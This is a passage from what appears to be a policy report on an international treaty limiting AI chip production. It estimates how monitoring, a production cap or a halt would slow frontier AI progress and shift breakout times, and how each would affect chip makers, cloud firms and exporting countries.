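Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of task length. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, it would take two years to grow fourfold instead of one, and the length of task that AI can handle would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

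### How well the model stands up

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used much the same methods but different amounts of compute. If the equation holds, the logarithm of task length should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. After giving each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, they found that a single slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation in 30 data points, which covered a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute.

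The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps partly because Meta trained Llama models of very different sizes on the same data, so the balance between data and model size changed from one model to the next. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 per cent. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the task lengths for most of the points from other benchmark scores, and they do not regard the test as decisive.

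The test also leaves out the second equation, which matters most for a limit on production. Comparing models that share the same algorithms shows how compute affects training, but it can't show whether more compute leads to better algorithms. The evidence for that is that compute and task length both grew steadily for six years, but so did many other things, including the number of researchers. Frontier compute growth has never halved, so there is no data on how task length would respond.

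China's short lag under export controls is only limited evidence of how much a worldwide limit on chip production would slow frontier AI, because Chinese developers could learn from developers elsewhere who had plentiful chips and kept advancing. Under a worldwide limit, no developers would be advancing with plentiful chips.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own spending on computing, in which spending growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings in task length they require come after the slowdown begins.

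The forecast is sensitive to the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data. When Whitfill and colleagues let the benefit of extra compute decline as compute grows, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability rose from two years to seven. The delays are more useful than the dates, because the trend behind the dates stops in 2025.

### If research compute stopped growing

Taken literally, the long-run rule says that ability would stop improving once compute stopped growing. That would take time, however, because researchers could still run experiments on the chips they had. The second equation shows how progress would fade. With *E* fixed, it becomes d*A*/d*t* = *gA*^(1−*β*), where *A* starts at 1 and *g* is the rate at which algorithms are improving when the freeze begins. Its solution is

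*A*(*t*)/*A*(0) = (1 + *βgt*)^(1/*β*).

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, so *g* = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25. If *β* is 1, algorithms would improve about 7-fold (1 + 5 × 1.25) over five years of frozen compute, compared with about 525-fold (3.5⁵) at the old pace. By the end of the fifth year, they would be improving by only about 19 per cent a year.

The value of *β* is an assumption, because Whitfill and colleagues use only the ratio *λ*/*β* ≈ 0.95. If doubling the number of experiments doubles the speed of research, *λ* is 1 and *β* is about 1. If many of the extra experiments duplicate each other, both are lower. For example, a *λ* of 0.5 would make *β* about 0.5.

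The next table shows, for different values of *β*, the gain in task length from better algorithms alone and the time the same gain would have taken at the pace of 2019 to 2025. It uses the estimate of 0.45 for *γ*.

| *β* | Algorithms after five years | Task length after five years | Time needed at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideas get no harder to find) | 525 times better | 17 times longer | 29 months |
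| 0.25 | 43 times better | 5.5 times longer | 17 months |
| 0.5 | 17 times better | 3.6 times longer | 13 months |
| 1 | 7 times better | 2.5 times longer | 9 months |
| 2 | 4 times better | 1.8 times longer | 6 months |

At the old pace, task length would have grown about 380-fold in five years. Even in the top row, where algorithms improve as fast as before, freezing compute would stop training runs from growing, so five years would bring less than two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

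The starting rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. With *β* at 1, algorithms would therefore improve between 4-fold and 19-fold in five years of frozen compute.

All of this assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits research. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which both matter, based on an estimate that researchers account for about two-thirds of the effect. In that version, halving compute growth cuts the growth of task length by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is larger under a complete freeze. If compute stayed constant while a developer's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, task length would in the long run double about every five years instead of levelling off.

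That figure could be much higher if AI systems do the research themselves, which the model assumes they won't. This assumption looks weaker than it did in 2025. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

### Monitoring, a cap and a halt compared

A cap at replacement level would let factories replace only the chips that wear out, but that level needs to be defined carefully. If chips last six years, a stock of 53 million H100-equivalents needs about 9 million new ones a year on average, a little over a quarter of estimated sales in 2026. But most of the stock is new, and only about half a million H100-equivalents would wear out in the first year, so a cap that followed actual failures would begin almost as strictly as a halt. A flat allowance of 9 million a year would let the stock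 grow to about 77 million in five years, before a wave of failures brought it back down in the sixth.

A cap also has to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips. Each chip Nvidia is making in 2026 has nearly the computing power of four H100s, so replacing old chips one for one could increase total computing power several times over. Even a cap measured in H100-equivalents would not account for improvements in memory and networking, which appear to be large based on Jason Li's figures.

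The table combines the reallocation estimate with the frozen-compute formula to estimate roughly how each rule would affect the frontier. It measures progress in months at the 2019–2025 pace and takes *β* between 0.5 and 1. It assumes that developers can use chips already on the way and take over everyone else's. It leaves out any limits on training runs, which could slow progress further under all three rules.

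| Rule from the end of 2026 | World's AI computing power after five years | Progress in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring without a cap | still growing | 40 to 46 months |
| Cap at replacement level | about level once chips on the way arrive | 19 to 23 months |
| Halt, if chips last six years | down by about two-fifths | 17 to 20 months |

The first row is below 60 months because developers cannot keep quadrupling their computing power every year when the world's total grows only 2.5-fold. At those rates, the five developers would be using every chip in about nineteen months and would then have to slow to the world's pace, which gives 46 months. The figure of 40 is for the case where their compute only doubles each year after that point.

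Even that may be too high. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. If chips keep giving about 30 per cent more computing power per dollar each year, spending would have to nearly double every year for the computing power sold to grow 2.5-fold annually. After five years, spending would be about $26 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of current world output. Unless the economy grows extraordinarily fast, growth in compute will slow even without a treaty.

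A cap or a halt would therefore delay frontier AI by about two years over its first five years. The delay would be shorter if spending flattens anyway, and shorter still if AI takes over the research. The delay would keep growing for as long as the limit lasted.

If chips last six years, a halt in production would slow frontier AI only slightly more in this period than a replacement-level cap. If they lasted only three, almost no chips from before the treaty would still work by its third anniversary, so a halt would slow AI far more than a cap that allowed replacements. A more permissive cap might let developers double their computing power each year, and would leave more room for permitted uses. By the rule of Whitfill and colleagues, this rate of growth would eventually halve the pace of progress.

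### What each rule does to breakout time

Monitoring alone gives governments less warning every year. The largest known training run is now OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Our World in Data. Suppose a treaty aims to prevent a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about ten times as large. A state with 500,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 per cent of the stock, would need

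10²⁸ ÷ (500,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about seven and a half months, if it ran the chips at half speed.

The table shows how that would change after three years if the state kept its share of the world's chips. The last column gives the time needed to reach the ability that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would produce in 2026, allowing for better algorithms (*β* = 1).

| Rule | State's computing power after three years | Time for 10²⁸ FLOP | Time for the same ability |
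|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring without a cap | 16 times as much | 15 days | 8 hours |
| Cap at replacement level | the same | 7.5 months | 7 weeks |
| Halt, if chips last six years | 6 per cent less | 8 months | 7 weeks |

Nobody could carry out a frontier run in eight hours, because gathering the chips, preparing the data and testing the result would take weeks at least, and a first attempt might fail. But the table shows that without a cap, computing power would soon stop being what limits a cheating state. With a cap or a halt, it would still matter after three years, although better algorithms would remove most of the treaty's warning time if the treaty never lowered its compute thresholds.

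The largest chip owners could move faster from the start. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which would be about 5 million H100-equivalents. If it could use them all together, it would need 23 days for 10²⁸ FLOP, and the United States would need about three days. In practice, each country's chips are spread across many buildings, and the largest single data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would take about eleven weeks. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Three more years of that growth would cut the eleven weeks to about two days. A cap would slow that growth only if it also kept owners from moving existing chips into larger sites.

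A state with its own chip plants could add new chips during a breakout. Under a replacement-level cap, its production lines would still be running, with spare capacity and trained staff. After a halt, it would take longer because the state would have to restart plants that had closed or turned to other work, and the first new chips would then take about four months to come out of the fab. A halt would therefore give other governments more warning of a breakout by such a state than a cap would, even though the two have almost the same effect on the stock of chips in the first few years.

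## Could better algorithms and scattered hardware make up for missing chips?

Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability, so a fixed compute threshold allows ever more capable models. Estimates of this decline range from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold a year. The low estimates come from comparisons that hold fixed either compute or both data and model size, which is closer to the situation a treaty would create. Training over the internet still uses about a thousandth of the compute of frontier training, but it already approaches the lowest proposed limits.

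### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much training compute a model needs to reach a fixed score. If a new method reaches the score with half the compute, it has an efficiency gain of two, and adopting it is like doubling the number of chips. The measure also includes gains from better training data, so the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

One way to measure efficiency gains is to pick a score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through the points. Few models are suitable, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that at that rate, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

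The other approach fits a statistical model to many AI models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. It assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is untrue and could bias the result in either direction.

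MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the first approach to models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models themselves, using a published recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimated the gain with model size and amount of data held fixed.

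| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | main training run, at a small fixed amount of compute | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach | fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | main training run, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.4) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | mostly the main training run | 3.5-fold (2 to 37) |
| Epoch AI | all training, best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
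| MIRI | catching up with existing models, forecast for one year | 20-fold (2 to 200) |

The ranges are 95 per cent intervals for Ho and Whitfill and 80 per cent intervals for Epoch AI and MIRI. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the studies count. The two highest figures include post-training, which has produced many of the recent gains, and the two lowest leave it out.

Estimates from other fields and methods are also close to threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halves every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold improvement a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about threefold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The image and language estimates share two authors, so their agreement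 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

If efficiency rises by a factor of *r* each year, a run of *C* FLOP will match today's run of *D* FLOP after

*t* = log(*D*/*C*) ÷ log *r* years.

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets thresholds at 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run at the lower threshold would match today's run at the upper one after about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3). By then, a cluster of sixteen H100s, small enough that it needn't be declared, could do in a week what would take it about two years now.

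| Gain per year | 10²² FLOP matches today's 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ FLOP matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 years | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |

Governments could lower the thresholds to keep up, but then they would have to monitor smaller and smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes the extreme case in which a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model and controls on compute would no longer work.

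The table probably overstates how fast the erosion would be under a treaty. Developers can train a model to do well on particular tests, so equal scores don't guarantee equal ability. All the rates also come from years when the world's compute was growing quickly, and a treaty would be meant to end that growth.

### Do the gains depend on compute?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that most past gains from better algorithms appeared only because developers were training larger models. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and removed recent improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Combined with the earlier switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by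 multiplying the separate effects.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. A model's prediction error, above some minimum, falls as a power of its training compute *C*. If the error is *aC*^(−*α*) with the old design and *bC*^(−*α*′) with the new one, setting the two errors equal shows that switching gives an efficiency gain proportional to

*C*^(1 − *α*/*α*′).

When the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. The Transformer's exponent was larger, so its advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a high target error to 29-fold at a lower one.

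Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, a better balance between model size and training data for 3.7-fold, and everything else for 2.6-fold. These multiply to a gain of about 3,400-fold since 2012, compared with about 20-fold for models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP. Over eleven years, that is 2.1-fold a year for developers whose compute was growing and 1.3-fold for those stuck at the small scale.

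If this is right, a limit on compute slows algorithmic progress in two ways. Developers can't get the larger gains that known methods give at greater scale, and they find it harder to recognise a good new method because it may look unimpressive in a small experiment.

Epoch AI accepts that scale matters but doubts that it explains everything. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves about five powers of ten beyond their experiments, and they did not test better data or post-training. Models also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which Epoch AI thinks better data explains more easily than scale does. Ho and colleagues let the exponents in their own model change over time and found the effect negligible, but this evidence is weak because compute and calendar time rose together in their data.

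Patel and Han's experiments show that some progress continues at a fixed scale. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, training with the 2025 recipe and text was about 15 times as efficient as training with those of 2019. Better text alone gave a 12-fold gain, and better model design gave a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han caution that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well. If so, careful selection would help someone training a small hidden model more than it would help a frontier developer.

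These results may still overstate algorithmic progress under a worldwide freeze. The people who devised the 2025 recipe worked in a field whose compute was growing several-fold a year, and they could draw on lessons from much larger experiments. On the other hand, the results leave out post-training and synthetic data (text written by other models).

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies the dispute to the draft by Scher and colleagues. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, Forethought finds that efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. A hundredfold gain takes 6.6 doublings, so at constant compute it would take about seven years instead of four. Even at the slower rate, most of the gain came from the invention of the Transformer.

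Other estimates of the time needed for a hundredfold gain are longer. Patel and Han's rate implies ten years. In Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown model, with research compute frozen, it would take about 14 years if *β*, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, is 0.5, and nearly 80 if *β* is 1. Under a freeze, better algorithms might therefore take seven years or more to make a threshold a hundred times weaker, at least for the main training run. Nobody has a comparable estimate for post-training, and a breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer could shorten the time at any point.

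Limiting only the largest training runs would delay AI progress less than also limiting the total number of chips, because researchers could still run more experiments every year if that total kept growing.

### AI that does AI research

These forecasts would fail if AI systems could find new methods much faster than people do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in compute or human staff, which is close to the situation under a freeze. In their model, that happens if

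(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra ability from better methods) > 1.

They measure ability in points on an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put both growth rates at threefold a year, so the return is 1. They take the last factor to be 6.5. An extra point of ability would then have to raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Their rough estimate since the arrival of coding agents is 9 per cent, so the product is

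1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

If the value is below 1, each round of improvement helps the next round less, and progress slows unless compute or staff grow. Cunningham and colleagues add that the 9 per cent figure has been rising.

The result also depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the return to research is log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 and the product is about 1.2, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If much of the measured progress came from larger training runs rather than research, the return is less than 1 and freezing the stock of chips would slow progress more. Epoch AI weighs the same two corrections and leans towards the view that compute is a serious bottleneck.

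Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Some of that help would continue under a chip freeze, because the AI agents can run on existing chips. But Anthropic's compute was also growing about fourfold a year, so we can't tell from this estimate how much faster research would go if compute stopped growing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

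In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more investment and more compute, which a treaty on chips would cut off. That may be changing, as The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind leader, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

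In a more direct test, Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. A world short of chips could not yet count on AI to invent algorithms that make up for the shortage. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

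Even very capable AI systems doing research would need chips, and under a freeze, the chips running them couldn't also be used for experiments. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, millions of virtual researchers might still be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

Barnett worries about small hidden clusters, because a trained model needs only a few chips to run. Once a model could do AI research well, such a cluster might be enough to keep improving AI methods, and limits on training would come too late.

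### Training across scattered sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) describes two ways of training a model on chips in different places. A large company can link several of its own data centres, or volunteers can pool their machines over the internet.

Companies already spread training runs across several large sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could be split among about a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Inspectors could find such sites because they are large and have dedicated fibre links, but a limit on the size of a single building would not limit the run. The draft by Scher and colleagues deals with this by counting chips that work together over a network as one cluster.

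Ordinary internet connections are a much greater obstacle. With the standard method, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Newer methods exchange less data, less often, but lose some efficiency. Training across eight sites instead of one reduces performance about as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If the same pattern held for 10,000 sites, the run would need about six times as much compute as it would at one site.

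Consumer hardware works too. *Agora* (2026) describes a model with 8.6 billion weights that 330 machines, most of them with consumer cards, trained at 63 per cent of the efficiency of a data centre. The model learned from 500 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and token, so the run used about

6 × 8.6 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

That is 20,000 times less than Grok 4's run, but more than twice the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval.

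In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what frontier runs use. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a larger run that was open to anyone and trained a model with 72 billion weights. The model performed competitively with models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, although differences in data and training make the comparison imprecise. The network that trained it performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second in late 2025. At that speed, it would take about 13 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 35 years to reach 10²⁷.

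Epoch AI finds that the compute used in internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days at its peak. A network with as much invested in equipment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI therefore thinks internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times as large as they were in 2025.

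Volunteers can already carry out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they probably couldn't reach 10²⁷ for several years, so a treaty that set its limit there would face little risk from them in that time. Open projects are also easy to notice because they have to recruit participants in public, and governments could prosecute the organisers. A state that secretly linked its own small sites would be harder to catch. It would lose some efficiency, but if the loss were no worse than Agora's, a thousand H100s would need about 18 days for 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 12.

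Barnett suggests several responses, including capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the cap on their size, and having internet providers help spot unusual traffic. All of them make monitoring more intrusive, and a capable state might defeat the traffic checks.

### Getting more from existing models

Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it run longer on each question. Early reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, matched ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute on some science and mathematics tests, according to estimates collected by Epoch AI. On such tasks, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁵.

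Developers have already taken much of the gain from longer reasoning, and further gains require more chips. A treaty that froze chip production would make long reasoning expensive, because every extra step uses chips that customers or researchers also want. Barnett notes that if dangerous abilities required very long reasoning, they might be practical only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

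However, better methods would let the existing chips do more work. *The Price of Progress* estimates that in recent years such methods alone have cut the cost of running a model threefold a year. If that continued, the same chips could do nine times as much work after two years. Like the training estimates, this one comes from a period of rapid growth in compute, and a freeze would probably slow the efficiency gains.

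Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, saves even more training compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and needed only 3 per cent of the compute. Counts of training compute usually leave out the compute used for the larger model, so distillation makes a small run look remarkably efficient.

Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up with a model that already exists. This makes it a serious problem for a treaty meant to stop existing abilities from spreading, because anyone could distill the downloadable models already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Distillation matters much less if the aim is to stop anyone from going beyond today's best models, and MIRI's 20-fold rate for catching up would then overstate the threat.

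When one model is trained on another's answers, a treaty could count the compute used to produce those answers towards the new model's limit. Inspectors would then have to know where the training data came from, which is harder to check than the number of chips.

### Should a treaty limit research as well?

In addition to controlling chips, Scher and colleagues would place legal limits on research. They would ban work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers to check that they complied.

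The main argument for limits on research is that a method can't be withdrawn once people know it. Governments can replace a monitoring system that fails, but Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He thinks some limits on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Their urgency depends on how fast algorithms improve. A tenfold improvement takes about nine months if methods improve 20-fold a year, and about five years if they improve 1.6-fold a year.

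Limits on research restrict what people may study and publish, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. Techniques that improve a general model can also improve medical software or weather forecasts, and researchers often can't tell beforehand what a result will be useful for. A vague law could also deter AI safety research. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that the ban would be narrow and the danger exceptional.

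Governments could reduce the conflict by requiring approval only for experiments above a certain amount of compute, leaving papers, teaching and small experiments unregulated. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that important methods show their benefits mainly at large scale, this rule would cover much of the research that matters, and inspectors would already be monitoring the chips.

It would miss the rest. The largest models that Patel and Han trained used 10¹⁹ FLOP each, which one H100 at half speed can perform in less than three hours. Researchers can work on better training data at that scale, and an inspector would have nothing to see. Patel and Han also relay the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that AI systems could find many such improvements by trial and error.

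Barnett replies that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so others would notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. This advantage is real but shrinking, since staff numbers at frontier developers have grown two- to threefold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Researchers could also move to countries outside the treaty, and states that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of secret laboratories too. Interviewing people would achieve little if AI systems took over the research.

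Forethought argues that research limits are less necessary if a treaty holds compute down, and less effective if it lets compute grow. AI 2040, a policy plan, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing work on algorithms. Forethought doubts that this could work, because larger experiments make good methods easier to spot. For example, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale, so someone would eventually have discovered the Transformer.

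There is a stronger case for limiting only methods for training across scattered sites. These methods directly make it harder for inspectors to find forbidden runs, and banning them would leave most other AI research alone. A ban would still hinder work done for other purposes, since Google DeepMind and Meta study the same methods partly to make use of older hardware and to keep training runs going when machines fail.

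## Who would gain and lose, and would they agree?

Monitoring chip production would cost the industry little money. Capping or halting production would remove most of its AI sales, although higher prices could make up for much of the loss under a cap. The United States would give up income and a lead it already has, while China would lose growth it is counting on. By early December 2026, no government had publicly proposed a limit on how many AI chips the world makes.

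### Chip designers and their suppliers

Nvidia has the most to lose. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it reported net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. About 93 per cent of that revenue came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75 per cent in its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

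Inspections would hardly affect those figures. A treaty might need 1,400 to 3,200 inspectors. If each cost $300,000 a year, including travel and equipment, the total would be less than $1 billion a year, and Nvidia takes in more than that in a day. Lost secrets and lost production time would probably cost chip makers more than the inspectors would. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on faster chips, which would hurt Nvidia more than the inspections would, because rivals could catch up if its designs stopped improving.

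A cap that only allowed worn-out chips to be replaced would limit sales to about 9 million H100-equivalents a year, or 27 per cent of estimated sales in 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is running at about $430 billion a year. If its market share and prices stayed the same, the cap would cut that revenue by more than $300 billion a year.

Prices would rise, though, because many customers would compete for few chips. Nvidia's production costs are about a quarter of its revenue. If its prices rose to *p* times their present level and its cost per chip stayed the same, its gross profit, as a share of today's, would be

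0.27 × (*p* − 0.25) ÷ 0.75.

Nvidia would keep 63 per cent of its gross profit if chip prices doubled, and nearly all of it if they tripled. Chinese companies paid about 2.6 times the ordinary price per unit of arithmetic for the H20, so some buyers would probably pay that much. But a treaty that also banned large training runs would remove some of the most eager buyers.

A cap on chips would therefore resemble an oil cartel's quotas, with the extra income going to whoever held the right to produce. Chip makers might resist the treaty less if governments gave them the quotas for free. If the quotas were auctioned instead, the public would get the money, and the companies would have a strong reason to fight the treaty.

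A halt would leave Nvidia with nothing to sell to data centres and large debts to its suppliers. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The new total is more than three years of production costs at the current rate. The companies would ask governments to absorb the loss.

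TSMC would lose a smaller share of its business, because most of its advanced wafers go to products other than AI chips and it could offer the freed capacity to phone and computer makers. But its advanced packaging lines would be nearly idle.

Memory makers could switch their HBM lines to ordinary memory, but the extra supply would lower its price. HBM brings in only about a tenth of DRAM revenue, so a fall of about 12 per cent in the price of ordinary memory would cost the industry as much as losing all its HBM sales.

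ASML sells to makers of every kind of advanced chip, so under a cap on AI chips it would lose some orders for new factories but keep most of its business. The veto over machine transfers that Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China is a bigger threat to it, because either country could block a sale for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Cloud companies and AI developers

Companies that already own chips could gain from a cap, above all Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own most of them. The hourly price of renting an AI chip was already rising in early 2026 and would presumably rise further if few new chips arrived. Owners could keep renting out old chips they had planned to replace. The largest cloud companies would also spend less on new chips. Nvidia's sales to these "hyperscale" customers came to $60.1 billion in its latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer.

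A ban on large training runs would have the opposite effect, because it would free chips that developers now use for research. If the five leading developers all used half their computing power for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, and all that research stopped, about 10 million of the 42 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2026 would become available for other work. If demand for that other work kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would absorb those chips in less than four months, and the ban would only delay the owners' gain.

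The effect on AI developers would depend on their contracts, such as Anthropic's agreement to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year. A developer with a long, fixed-price contract for existing chips would gain when rents rose. One committed to paying for data centres still under construction might owe money for chips that no factory could make, or for research computing that it could no longer use. The national laws implementing a treaty would need to release both sides from such contracts or compensate them.

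Leading developers would also get protection from competitors. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they could keep selling the models they already trained, while a newcomer could not legally train anything comparable. They would save the cost of the next model too. But their investors expected rapid growth when they invested, and might not be content with steady income from models that could not improve much.

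### Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan

Monitoring would cost these four exporters little income, but it would bring foreign inspectors into some of their most important companies. A cap or a halt would seriously harm South Korea's economy. Samsung and SK hynix sold an estimated $16.3 billion of HBM in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $65 billion a year, in an economy of roughly $1.9 trillion. Sales overstate the contribution to national income, because some of the money pays for imported machines and materials. The larger risk is a fall in the price of ordinary memory, which the two companies sell in far greater quantities.

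Taiwan would worry about its security as well as its income. Many people there see the world's reliance on TSMC as a reason for other countries to help defend the island against China, and a halt would weaken that reason. Even monitoring would be awkward, because China could veto the technical body's decisions on TSMC's plants. Taiwan was among the disputes still open between the United States and China when their presidents met in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

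The Netherlands and Japan would give up part of their control over their own exports. The Dutch government already objects to the MATCH Act in the US Congress, and it would have similar reasons to object to a US–Chinese veto. But a treaty could help Dutch and Japanese toolmakers by replacing American rules that change from year to year with a stable list. Scher and colleagues expect that countries with particular influence over AI development may join the Executive Council. ASML's monopoly gives the Dutch a strong claim to a seat, and they would be wise to insist on one before agreeing.

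### Ordinary users

People who use AI through a website or an app would notice little change under monitoring alone. Under a cap, they would compete for a nearly fixed supply of computing power, so prices would rise or companies would ration use. Better software could offset some of this, since it has recently cut the cost of running a model about threefold a year. A halt would have the same effects at first, and they would worsen as chips failed. If the treaty also stopped large training runs, users would lose any benefits future models might have brought to medicine, science and everyday work. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of beneficial AI as a drawback of their plan.

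Gamers might gain. It would take roughly fifty 24-gigabyte gaming cards to reach the memory limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so hardly any household would have to declare its cards. Nvidia's products outside data centres brought in $8.2 billion in its latest quarter. If Nvidia could sell fewer data-centre chips, it would have good reason to put more effort into gaming cards, and the memory they need would become cheaper.

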